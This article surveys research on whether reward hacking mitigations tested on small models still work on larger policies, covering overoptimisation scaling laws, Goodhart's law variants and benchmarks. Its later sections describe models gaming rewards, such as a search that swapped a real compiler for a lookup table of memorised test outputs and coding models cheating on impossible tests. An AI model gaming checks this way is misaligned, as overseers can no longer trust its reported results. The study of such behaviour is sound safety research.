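# Do reward hacking mitigations tested on small models keep working as the policy outgrows its reward model?

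## What does it mean for a policy to outgrow its reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare pairs of responses and pick the better one, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks. They then train the language model, called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This score is a proxy reward because it only approximates what people want. A policy can raise its score with confident padding or, as Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by repeating rare tokens that the reward model overrates. Getting a high proxy reward in a way the designers would not endorse is called reward hacking.

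Researchers have proposed many changes to the reward, the training or the data to reduce reward hacking or the misalignment that follows from it. Testing one of these mitigations takes at least one training run and usually several, so most tests use small models. Deployed policies are much larger, and may be better at the task than whatever scores them. Whether a small-model result carries over to them depends on what changes as the policy grows, and "outgrowing the reward model" can refer to several changes.

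### Scores, samples and distance

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that gives one number for a prompt and a response. Its training data are pairs in which a person preferred response a to response b. The standard loss, which appears in *SuperHF* (2023), is

loss = −log σ(R(a) − R(b)),

averaged over the pairs. R is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If a leads by 2 points, the model is predicting an 88% chance that a person would pick a; if the scores are equal, 50%. Only differences count, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself, and researchers often shift the scale so that the starting policy averages zero.

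Reinforcement learning then runs in a loop. The policy produces responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, often with a penalty for straying far from the starting policy. Besides models of human preferences, developers also use verifiers, which are automatic checkers such as a maths answer-checker, a test suite, or a language model applying a list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats all of these as proxies. A language-model judge's blind spots affect the scores it gives, and a program that checks only final answers gives full marks to a lucky guess.

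Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to optimise against a reward model, and it leaves the policy's weights unchanged. It draws n responses to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With n = 1 this is the original policy, and a larger n selects more strongly for proxy reward.

Both methods move the outputs away from those of the starting policy, and KL divergence measures how far. For each response drawn from the optimised policy, one divides its probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy and takes the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over many responses, in nats when the logarithm is natural. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses this number as the amount of optimisation, and gives the special case where one keeps only responses from a set that the starting policy produces with probability p. The divergence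 is then −log p, which is larger for rarer sets. For best-of-n the usual formula is log n − (n−1)/n, so the best of 1,000 samples has a divergence of 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats.

That figure is an upper bound. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) disproved the claim that the formula is exact and showed that the true divergence can be far lower. If a policy has only two equally likely outputs, for example, the divergence cannot exceed log 2 (about 0.69 nats), but the formula grows without limit as n increases. For long free-form responses, where the same text rarely appears twice among n samples, the formula is close to correct.

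### The gold model and its proxies

To tell whether a rising score means better responses, researchers have to measure true quality throughout optimisation. Using human raters at every stage, for many reward models, is too expensive. In October 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human raters with a model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and most later work on the subject borrows from their design.

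"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used the 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system, and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. The researchers sampled pairs of responses from the policy and marked the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, once by best-of-n and once by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. The gold score affected training only through the comparisons, as human opinion does in ordinary RLHF.

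Typically, proxy reward keeps climbing, while gold reward climbs less at first, then flattens and falls. Gold reward peaks at the turning point, and the stage after it, when proxy reward still rises but gold reward falls, is overoptimisation. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy gets better at earning proxy reward on new prompts as well as old ones, but proxy reward doesn't quite measure the right thing.

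The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" from the experiment illustrates this. Among 10 samples, the answer that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100, it was a sentence about a tornado stirring up debris, with a proxy reward nearly four times the sponge's and a gold reward of −0.34. Results on single questions are noisy, though. Among 30,000 samples, the top answer was a pompous definition of a pothole, and its gold reward of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. The gold model is a reference point and can also be wrong.

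Averaged over many prompts the curves are smooth enough to fit. Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence and give the gold reward R as

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Roughly, α measures the gain in true quality per unit of distance while the proxy is still a good guide, and β measures how strongly the curve bends down as the proxy stops being one. In the reinforcement learning formula, α is the gold reward at d = 1. That formula has infinite slope at d = 0, and the paper warns against trusting it there. Gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n, where it equals α²/(4β), and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The paper labels one of its plots as if α/(2β) were the height of the best-of-n peak, but it is the peak's location.

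The peak's position and height depend strongly on β. Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.2. Best-of-n then peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, with a gold reward of 1.25. Halving β moves the peak to 25 nats and doubles its height. Best-of-n can't reach 25 nats in practice because it would take about 200 billion samples per prompt, so optimising that far requires reinforcement learning.

The work was influential because its fits predicted results beyond the data used to choose them. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment out to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats, and the curve still followed the formula. The coefficients also changed smoothly with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, they could hold α constant across all proxy sizes and vary only β, which was smaller for larger proxies. Policy size mattered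 much less, as the two policies they compared, with 1.2B and 6B parameters, peaked at almost the same KL divergence. If such regularities hold in general, researchers can use measurements on small models to forecast what happens on larger ones.

The design has two limits that affect how later results should be read. First, KL divergence can be used to compare amounts of optimisation within one method but not between methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n for the same gain. Second, the experiment cannot detect errors that the gold model shares with its proxies, or any gap between what labellers pick and what they really want. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) had a similar problem in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their 32B gold judge for creative writing agreed with readers' votes on 79% of story pairs. It clearly preferred the policies from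 one of their two training recipes, but a different judge preferred that recipe in only 42 of 80 pairs of outputs. On tasks with known answers, such as school mathematics, researchers can avoid the problem by using the answer key as the gold evaluator, but they can then study only tasks with answer keys.

### Why the gold curve bends

The general principle is Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits it into four mechanisms, formalising Garrabrant's earlier blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*. The split is useful because a mitigation that deals with one mechanism may do nothing about another.

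Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy reward. If the proxy equals true quality plus an independent random error, choosing the response with the highest proxy reward selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. When quality and error are both normally distributed, the real share of an apparent gain is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances, so half the gain is real if the variances are equal. More selection still improves true quality in this case.

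Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation produces responses unlike any in the reward model's comparison data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model might learn to score length highly. This works until the policy produces answers longer than any in the data, and the extra length adds nothing or does harm.

Causal Goodhart happens when the proxy relies on a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. Length is again an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so length predicts quality, but padding an uninformative answer does not make it more informative.

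Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent that has its own goal and exploits its knowledge of the measure. Garrabrant's example is an aspiring basketball player who lies about their height.

Gao and colleagues tie these mechanisms to their formulas. Noise alone would slow the gold curve's rise but could never turn it downward, so they attribute the fall, and most of β, mainly to the extremal mechanism. The regressional part appears as the difference between the slope of the proxy curve and α. They expected no adversarial effect because their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warned that the fitted laws might break down once policies could. This complicates extrapolation from small models, which are the least likely to show the adversarial effect.

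### Three ways to outgrow a reward model

In the plainest sense, a policy outgrows its reward model when it has more parameters. This has long been normal. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, describes the reward model as usually much smaller than the language model. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports using a single 6B reward model for policies of every size. A 175B reward model might have predicted preferences better, but such models were less stable in training and required far more compute to use. In preliminary experiments, the 6B models led to equally strong policies.

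A policy can also outgrow its reward model in judgement, by becoming better at telling good answers from bad. Since that is hard to measure directly, researchers often compare how well the two models solve the task. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style mathematics, with rewards from a smaller judge whose weights stayed fixed. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it, with no change in either model's parameter count, peaking at about 72.6% in the plain setup. Its accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising.

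Lastly, training can apply more optimisation than the reward model's data support. The policy has then passed the turning point, but this doesn't indicate how capable it is. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons scored barely better than chance, and that larger reward models did not need substantially fewer comparisons to pass that threshold. Above it, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no improvement over one pass, whereas four times as many comparisons helped a good deal.

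A company's next policy tends to be larger, more capable and more heavily trained than its last, but experiments have shown that, for any two of these properties, one can change without the other.

A reward model's size is a poor guide to how well it judges responses. In *Skywork-Reward* (2024), a 27B reward model ranked first on RewardBench, ahead of a 340B one. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a 1.7B model beats a 4B model from the same series on one benchmark, 72.9 to 69.5, but loses to it on another. Two 8B models in that paper, trained on identical data but from different base models, score 73.3 and 80.0. Larger reward models in the same family usually judge better, but when the policy and reward model come from different families, the ratio of their parameter counts is weak evidence of whether the policy has outgrown the reward model.

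A model's accuracy as a judge is a poor guide to how well it works as a reward model. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size, but the quick ones trained the better policy, by the gold judge's scores, in seven of eight matched comparisons. (The two groups of judges were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.) *EvoLM* (2026) trained an 8B policy against judges from 0.6B to 32B and got its best policy from the 1.7B judge, though by a small margin. That policy scored 69.3% on the paper's benchmarks, compared with 66.5% to 69.0% for policies trained against the larger judges. A fixed test set measures accuracy on ordinary responses, but training keeps producing new ones, disproportionately those the judge gets wrong.

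Heavy optimisation can also defeat a judge much bigger than the policy. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a 0.5B policy on school mathematics against three judges with about 15 or 16 times its parameters. Before training, the judges accepted between 16% and 28% of the policy's wrong answers. After 100 steps, a Qwen judge accepted 47%, a Llama judge 76% and an OLMo judge 89%. These were off-the-shelf instruction-following models with no extra training as judges, so optimisation had exceeded the limits of their general ability to spot wrong answers, rather than the limits of comparison data collected for the task. Across all twelve pairings in the study, the depth of hacking correlated more strongly with the judge's accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones (a rank correlation of −0.69) than with the capability gap between judge and policy on the task (−0.30).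 Twelve pairings are too few to show that the difference is real, and the larger of the two policies had only 1.5B parameters. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the capability gap alone determines how severe the hacking becomes.

When an experimenter replaces a policy with one ten times larger and changes nothing else, the size gap changes by a known amount. The judgement gap probably changes too, by an amount nobody knows without measuring it. The amount of optimisation may also differ, because in the comparison by Gao and colleagues the larger policy had moved a shorter KL distance after the same number of steps. If a mitigation then fails, any of these three changes could be responsible.

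### What can happen to a mitigation as scale rises

Testing a mitigation across scale requires a model ladder, which is a series of models of increasing size trained in the same way. At each size, the experimenter trains the policy with and without the mitigation and compares the results using a gold evaluator. Suppose a small policy hacks in 40% of its responses without the mitigation and 10% with it, a reduction of three quarters. The table shows four possible outcomes for a larger policy, using invented numbers.

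| Outcome | Hacking without the mitigation | Hacking with it | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | 60% | 15% | It still removes three quarters |
| Weakens | 60% | 45% | It now removes one quarter |
| Reverses | 60% | 70% | It does harm |
| Becomes unnecessary | 2% | 2% | There is little left to remove |

The column without the mitigation is needed to interpret the treated policy's hacking rate, though it is easy to skip because it requires a training run that one expects to go badly. Without that column, a low rate in the large treated policy could mean either that the mitigation still works or that it is no longer needed. A developer would want to keep the mitigation in the first case and perhaps drop it in the second. A higher rate is also ambiguous. In the first row, the large treated policy hacks more than the small one, 15% against 10%, although the mitigation is just as effective.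 The 15% should still matter to someone deciding whether to deploy the larger policy.

When the outcome is a quality score instead of a rate, the same comparison needs an upper reference, such as a policy trained directly on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues measured their mitigation this way, a form of debate in which the policy also plays a critic that attacks each solution before the judge decides. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with it and 77.3% with true answers as the reward, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the untreated policy and the upper reference. On a ladder, that percentage would stay level if the mitigation held, shrink if it weakened and turn negative if it reversed. If the untreated policy reaches the upper reference, the mitigation becomes unnecessary.

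Comparing only peak accuracy can mislead, however. Debate's two-point gain was modest, and its more valuable effect was to keep accuracy near its peak for many more steps while the untreated policy's accuracy declined. A developer without gold labels cannot tell when accuracy peaks and so cannot choose to stop training there. A comparison therefore needs to measure accuracy at least twice, at the peak and after a fixed amount of training, because a mitigation could keep working by one measure while weakening by the other.

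"Unnecessary" is the hardest verdict to establish. If a large untreated policy shows almost no hacking, it may have stopped hacking, or its hacks may have become too subtle for the gold evaluator to detect. The measured hacking rate would be low in both cases. Checking against an answer key distinguishes them for final answers, but a gold model can do so only if someone has checked it on the outputs of the largest policy in the ladder.

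## Does a larger policy exploit a fixed reward model more?

Judging a mitigation at several policy sizes requires knowing how much policies of each size hack without it. Experiments disagree on whether larger policies hack a fixed reward model more, and much of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring different quantities.

### Gain, turning point and gap

The gain is the rise in gold reward from the start of optimisation to the turning point. Researchers locate the turning point by KL divergence or by training steps. The gap is proxy reward minus gold reward at a given moment, which is the improvement that appears in the reward model's scores but not in the gold evaluator's.

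The peak gold reward can change while the divergence at which it occurs stays the same. In the earlier best-of-n example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, gold reward peaked at 1.25, at a divergence of 6.25 nats. If both coefficients are a fifth lower for a larger policy, at 0.8 and 0.16, gold reward peaks at 1.0, still at 6.25 nats. The location of the peak in the reinforcement learning formula also depends only on the ratio of α to β, so lowering both by the same proportion doesn't move it. Someone who looked only at the lower peak might wrongly conclude that the larger policy had started to overoptimise sooner.

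The gap between proxy and gold reward can also mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small policy gains 2.0 points of proxy reward and 1.2 of gold reward, while a large one gains 1.5 and 0.7. The gap grows by 0.8 points for both, so by that measure they exploit the reward model equally. But 0.8 points is 40% of the small policy's proxy gain and 53% of the large one's. A developer who sees only proxy reward should therefore discount the large policy's gain more heavily.

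### Two policies against the same reward model

Gao and colleagues optimised a 1.2B and a 6B policy against a 12M reward model. The 6B policy began with a higher gold reward and gained less before peaking, most visibly under best-of-n. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so the larger policy did not overoptimise sooner. The results were similar with a 3B reward model.

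The usual formula for KL divergence under best-of-n depends only on n, so two peaks at the same divergence are also at the same n. Using the reward model to select from more samples therefore stopped improving results at about the same n for both policies.

The 1.2B and 6B policies were about 100 and 500 times the size of the 12M reward model, but only the 6B policy was larger than the 3B reward model, at twice its size. If having more parameters than the reward model mattered in itself, the comparison between the two policies should have looked different with the 3B reward model than with the 12M one, but it looked similar.

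Gao and colleagues offer a tentative explanation, which treats RLHF as Bayesian inference. When training maximises average reward minus λ times the KL divergence, the best possible policy gives each response y a probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/λ).

Here π₀ is the starting policy, which acts as a prior, and R is the reward model's score. A larger policy has a different π₀ because it imitates the human demonstrations more accurately, but the exponential factor stays the same. If λ is 1 and the reward model overrates one response by 2 points relative to another, the error multiplies the odds of the overrated response by about 7.4 at any policy size.

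The argument has gaps. The formula assumes a KL penalty, and these runs had none. Gao and colleagues connect the two through another of their findings, that a penalty acted like early stopping, but they suspect that this finding is sensitive to training settings. The formula also describes the best policy that training could reach. Real runs stop well before that, so a larger policy could still find the overrated responses faster. (In these runs it apparently did not, since the 6B policy moved a shorter KL distance in the same number of steps.)

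The prior may also get worse as the policy grows. A 1.2B model will almost never write a long, convincing and wrong proof, but a much larger model might write one often enough for training to reinforce it. Exploitation would then increase with policy size even with a fixed reward model. This is consistent with the formula, but an experiment with two weak policies could hardly have revealed it.

Gao and colleagues note that they tested only two policy sizes and may have missed a trend. The sizes differ by a factor of five, and two points are too few to tell a flat line from a gentle slope. The gold model also had 6B parameters, no more than the larger policy, so the experiment provides little evidence about policies more capable than the gold model.

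Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used this design again in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with a much larger gold model (70B parameters) and proxies of 0.6B to 4B. They were studying how the achievable gain depends on the amount of comparison data, so they drew all their responses from one fixed 4B policy. Their results therefore don't show whether a larger policy exploits a fixed reward model more.

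### Sudden changes in simpler agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) reported a more worrying result in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, nine months before Gao and colleagues published. They studied reinforcement learning agents in simulations, where the designer can write down both the true reward and a flawed substitute for it. They tested nine flawed rewards across four environments: traffic control, regulation of a simulated COVID-19 outbreak, blood glucose management and the Atari game Riverraid. Some of these rewards gave one part of the goal too little weight, and others replaced the goal with something similar that was easier to measure.

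The researchers then made the agents more capable by enlarging the policy network, letting the agent choose its actions more finely, reducing the noise in its observations, or training it for longer. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. True reward fell with capability for five of the nine flawed rewards, and for four of those five the fall came with a sudden change in behaviour, which the researchers call a phase transition.

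In one traffic simulation, the policy controls a car joining a highway from a ramp. The true goal is a short average commute, but the proxy is average speed. Smaller policies merged the car onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp. Stopping the car raises the average speed because merging would slow the many cars already on the highway, but it lengthens the average commute because the stopped car never arrives.

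This appears to contradict Gao and colleagues' result, but they compared policies at equal KL divergence, whereas Pan and colleagues compared agents by their behaviour after training. A more capable agent may therefore simply have moved further along the same kind of curve. Longer training, one of Pan and colleagues' four kinds of capability, is more optimisation by definition.

The simulated agents also started without the broad range of behaviour that a language model learns from human text before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning mostly shifts the odds among responses the language model could already produce. In the simulations, a larger network could learn a strategy that a smaller one could not learn at all, which would help to explain the sharp thresholds. Ordinary RLHF is closer to the language model experiment. But the simulations may be the better guide when reinforcement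 learning teaches a model new skills over long tasks, as it now does for coding agents.

Thresholds make it hard to extrapolate from small models. If every policy tested is too small to discover the trick with the stopped car, the true reward can look good at every size. A smooth curve fitted to those results would not predict whether the next larger policy will discover the trick.

### Smaller gains from 9B to 200B

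In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested far larger policies, using GLM models with 9B, 32B and 200B parameters. They kept the reward model and training recipe fixed across policy sizes. With a 32B reward model, the average gain on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4% for the 9B policy to 1.9% for the 200B policy. The benchmarks were MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

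These figures are percentage points of accuracy. In one of the 9B runs, for example, MATH rose from 48.2 to 53.5, GPQA from 27.8 to 32.6 and LiveCodeBench from 21.0 to 24.3. Hou and colleagues describe the trend as inverse scaling and suggest that inaccurate reward models may be the cause. That could be right, but a shrinking gain is not by itself evidence of reward hacking, because several other things would also shrink it.

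The simplest explanation is that a better policy has fewer mistakes left to correct. Suppose the 9B policy started at 50% accuracy and the 200B policy at 78% (both accuracies are invented). A gain of 4.4 points would remove 8.8% of the smaller policy's errors, and a gain of 1.9 points would remove 8.6% of the larger one's. By that measure, training would have helped them about equally.

A related cause is that a better policy's responses may differ less in quality, which leaves less to select from. The theory in Aouad and colleagues makes this precise. They model gold rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that

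gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With plenty of comparisons and a divergence of 4.5 nats, the gain cannot exceed 3σ. If σ is 0.5 for a small policy and 0.3 for a large one, the maximum gain falls from 1.5 to 0.9. The bound applies to any method of using the comparisons, so the maximum would fall even if the reward model had no exploitable flaws.

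When responses vary less in quality, ordinary noise also makes up more of an apparent gain. Under regressional Goodhart, half of the gain is real when quality and the reward model's errors have equal variance. If a larger policy's responses have half the standard deviation in quality, their variance is a quarter as large, and with the same errors the real share falls to 0.25/1.25, or 20%. The reward model is then less useful for this policy, and the policy has arguably outgrown it. But more selection still improves true quality, so the policy has not passed a turning point.

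Finally, the same training recipe may optimise policies of different sizes by different amounts. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the larger policy moved a shorter KL distance over the same training. If a 200B policy likewise moves a shorter distance than a 9B policy, more training steps may be enough to recover part of the missing gain.

An experimenter would have to record proxy reward and accuracy throughout training at every policy size to separate these causes. If the larger policy is hacking the reward model, proxy reward should keep climbing while accuracy falls from its peak. If it merely has little left to gain, or has moved only a short distance, accuracy should flatten or rise slowly. Hou and colleagues reported that reward rose steadily over more than 200,000 training prompts, while accuracy on most reasoning tasks improved early and then levelled off. Proxy reward therefore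 became a poor guide to accuracy, but their results don't show how this gap changes with policy size, because they report only accuracy when comparing policy sizes.

Hou and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 200B reward model, and gains again shrank as policies grew, even though no policy had more parameters than the reward model. This weakens the idea that the policy's size relative to its reward model caused the decline, although a 200B reward model may still judge poorly.

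### Wider ranges in 2026

The evidence from before 2025 is therefore incomplete. Larger language models gained less from the same reward model, and they did not overoptimise at a smaller KL divergence in the one comparison that measured this. Studies from 2026 cover more model sizes and replace the standard reward model with language-model judges, lists of criteria and simple scoring rules.

Their results differ. With a fixed 4B judge that reasons before its verdict, Raychev and colleagues saw an 8B policy reach its gold peak much earlier in training than smaller policies did. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that, in medical question answering, undeserved credit from a weak verifier grew by about the same amount for 7B, 14B and 32B policies. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues,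 2026) found that, for models that answer questions about images, the hacking rate fell from 42.6% at 2B to 18.3% at 32B, though training still made over half of the 32B model's responses worse.

Some of the differences between these results come from how they were measured. The 8B policy peaked after fewer training steps, but this may be because it moved away from the starting policy faster, not because it peaked at a smaller KL divergence. Gao and colleagues could distinguish these explanations because they recorded KL divergence at both policy sizes. The hacking rate for image questions and the undeserved credit for medical answers are proportions of different things, so their trends could differ even if the policies behaved alike.

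The rewards also have different exploitable flaws. The image experiment used a crude rule that strongly favoured refusing to answer, which a small policy can exploit as easily as a large one. If a reward's errors are subtler, a larger policy may find more of them to exploit.

The 2026 studies make it unlikely that a single law relates policy size to reward hacking. Depending on the reward and the measure, a larger policy can leave hacking unchanged, reduce it or make the decline start earlier. A researcher testing a mitigation therefore needs to measure how hacking changes with policy size without the mitigation, using the same reward model, rather than rely on results from another one.

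### Finished models answer a different question

Comparisons of finished coding models seem to offer simpler evidence that the problem shrinks with capability. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, a coding agent receives a written specification and visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. Hidden tests combine the features. For example, a visible test for a database might check that it can join two tables, while a hidden test joins them, groups the results and filters the groups in a single query. The specification requires everything in the hidden tests, so Zhao and colleagues treat the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate as a measure of reward hacking.

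Almost every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but pass rates on the hidden tests varied much more. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden pass rates, though even the strongest models had a gap. The gap at the 90th percentile also grew with task size, by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, but with a lot of scatter (R² = 0.21).

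However, Zhao and colleagues compared finished models from several developers and did no training themselves. The models differ in size, data, reinforcement learning and much else. To test whether a larger policy exploits a fixed reward more, researchers would need to train several sizes of model from one family on the same visible tests and track each model's hidden pass rate during training.

Their measure also means something different from the proxy-gold gap in a training run. Visible pass rates were nearly constant, so the trend in the gap mostly reflects hidden pass rates, which can be expected to be higher for stronger models. Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each database feature, and the pieces could not share the information that a combined query needs. One such program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones.

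An experiment with broader visible tests supports this reading. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task, rose by 25 points on a C compiler task, and barely moved on several others. If agents had only been neglecting work that the visible tests did not cover, adding tests for that work should have closed the gaps more reliably, so some agents probably could not do it.

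Some of the benchmark's agents use a search procedure that generates many candidate programs and favours those with high visible scores. This is the part of the benchmark closest to optimisation against a fixed reward, and it is similar to best-of-n with the visible tests as the proxy. On the C compiler task, one search produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It then replaced that program with a 2,900-line lookup table of memorised outputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the hidden ones.

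In the same group's earlier experiments on speeding up GPU programs, longer search also widened the gap between success on the visible measure and success in realistic use, from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. So a stronger model can narrow the gap while more search widens it, and an experiment that increases both could widen or narrow it.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025), another benchmark of finished models, shows nearly the opposite trend. Its coding tasks have tests that conflict with their specifications, so a model can pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5, the best performer in the study, cheated on 54.0% of the harder set. But newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The two benchmarks are compatible because a stronger model is more likely to succeed honestly when it can, but its extra skill may only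 make it better at cheating when it can't.

The Claude exception suggests that training can outweigh capability. Two closely related DeepSeek models give stronger evidence, because they have the same number of parameters. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), R1-Zero, which had undergone large-scale reinforcement learning, exploited the benchmark's tasks at a rate of 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for V3. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which quotes these figures, warns against inferring a general effect of scale from differences between finished models, because training, prompting and the choice of tasks vary along with size.

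The table gives the direction of each result as the policy or model becomes larger or more capable.

| Study | Sizes or capability compared | Quantity measured | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt | Simulated agents, varied in four ways | True reward after training | Falls for five of nine flawed rewards, suddenly for four |
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2B and 6B | Gain in gold reward | Falls |
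| Gao and colleagues | 1.2B and 6B | KL divergence at the turning point | Almost unchanged |
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2B and 6B | Proxy-gold gap | Almost unchanged |
| Hou and colleagues | 9B to 200B | Gain in benchmark accuracy | Falls from 4.4 to 1.9 points |
| Raychev and colleagues | 0.6B to 8B, reasoning judge | Training step of the gold peak | Earlier for the 4B and 8B policies |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 7B, 14B and 32B | Growth in undeserved credit | Almost unchanged |
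| Yao and colleagues | 2B to 32B | Hacking rate | Falls from 42.6% to 18.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Finished models, ranked by MMLU | Visible minus hidden pass rate | Falls |
| *ImpossibleBench* | Finished models, ranked by coding performance | Cheating rate on impossible tasks | Generally rises, with exceptions |

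## Must the reward model grow with the policy?

The most direct way to stop a policy outgrowing its reward model is to improve the reward model, by making it larger, training it on more comparisons, or retraining it as the policy changes. There is good evidence that each of these can help a policy of a given size. It is harder to establish whether a larger policy needs a better reward model, because experimenters have to vary both the policy's size and the reward model's quality, and few have.

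### Larger reward models against one policy

In the sweep of reward model sizes by Gao and colleagues, larger reward models gave a smaller β under reinforcement learning, so the gold curve bent down less. A small fall in β matters a great deal. Substituting the turning point d = e^(α/β − 1) into the reinforcement learning formula gives a peak gold reward of

β · e^(α/β − 1).

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, gold reward peaks at 1.79 after 20 nats. If a larger reward model lowers β to 0.3, the peak rises to 3.09 and comes after 106 nats. Cutting β by a quarter therefore raises peak gold reward by 73% and lets the policy train much longer before gold reward declines.

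The threshold of about 2,000 comparisons was no lower for larger reward models, though Gao and colleagues warn that some of their other internal results contradicted this. Above the threshold, larger reward models generally improved faster as data increased. Gao and colleagues also suspected, on weak evidence, that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. If they are right, a developer could choose a reward model by its held-out loss and ignore its size.

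The experiment may overstate how much a larger reward model helps. The gold model had 6B parameters and the same architecture as the proxies, so a 3B proxy could resemble it more closely than any reward model resembles a human rater. The sweep also used only one policy, so it can't show whether a larger policy would have needed a larger reward model.

### Judges larger than the policy

Raychev and colleagues varied the sizes of both the policy and the reward model, using Qwen3 models and a creative writing task. They first trained a 32B gold judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. The gold judge then labelled about 22,000 pairs of human-written stories, and they trained judges of 0.6B to 14B on these labels. Finally, they trained policies of 0.6B to 8B to write stories that these smaller judges preferred.

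The researchers trained the policy with online direct preference optimisation (DPO). At each step, the policy wrote two stories for the same prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. If the verdicts didn't cancel out, the update made the winning story more likely relative to the losing one. The researchers saved a sample of the policy's stories every 10 steps for about 460 steps. The gold judge compared stories from different runs and stages, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison.

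Some judges gave their verdict immediately, and others reasoned first. With answer-only judges, a 4B policy reached higher gold ratings when the judge was larger, even when the judge was larger than the policy. Averaged over the five best snapshots of each run, the policy's rating was 1467 with a 4B judge, 1513 with an 8B judge and 1630 with a 14B judge. In a fit to all the runs, the rating rose by 136 points for each doubling of an answer-only judge's size and by 176 for each doubling of the policy's size. Rating leads of 136 and 176 points correspond to winning about 69% and 73% of comparisons decided by the gold judge. With reasoning judges, the gains per doubling were 116 and 119 points, but the pattern was less regular, and training with the 8B judge produced a slightly better policy than training with the 14B one.

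The fit accounts for 95% of the variation in ratings, but it uses six coefficients to fit only 16 data points, each from a single run. Raychev and colleagues present it as a summary of those runs and warn against using it to predict the next doubling.

The runs also give limited evidence about how judge size and policy size interact, because the researchers varied judge size only with the 4B policy and policy size only with a 4B judge. They never paired the 8B policy with the 14B judge, or the smallest policy with the smallest judge, and those pairings would show whether larger policies need larger judges. Without them, the fit has to assume that a larger judge has the same effect, in points, on every policy. Hou and colleagues did vary both sizes, but they compared benchmark accuracy, which can't show how much of the shrinking gain came from reward hacking.

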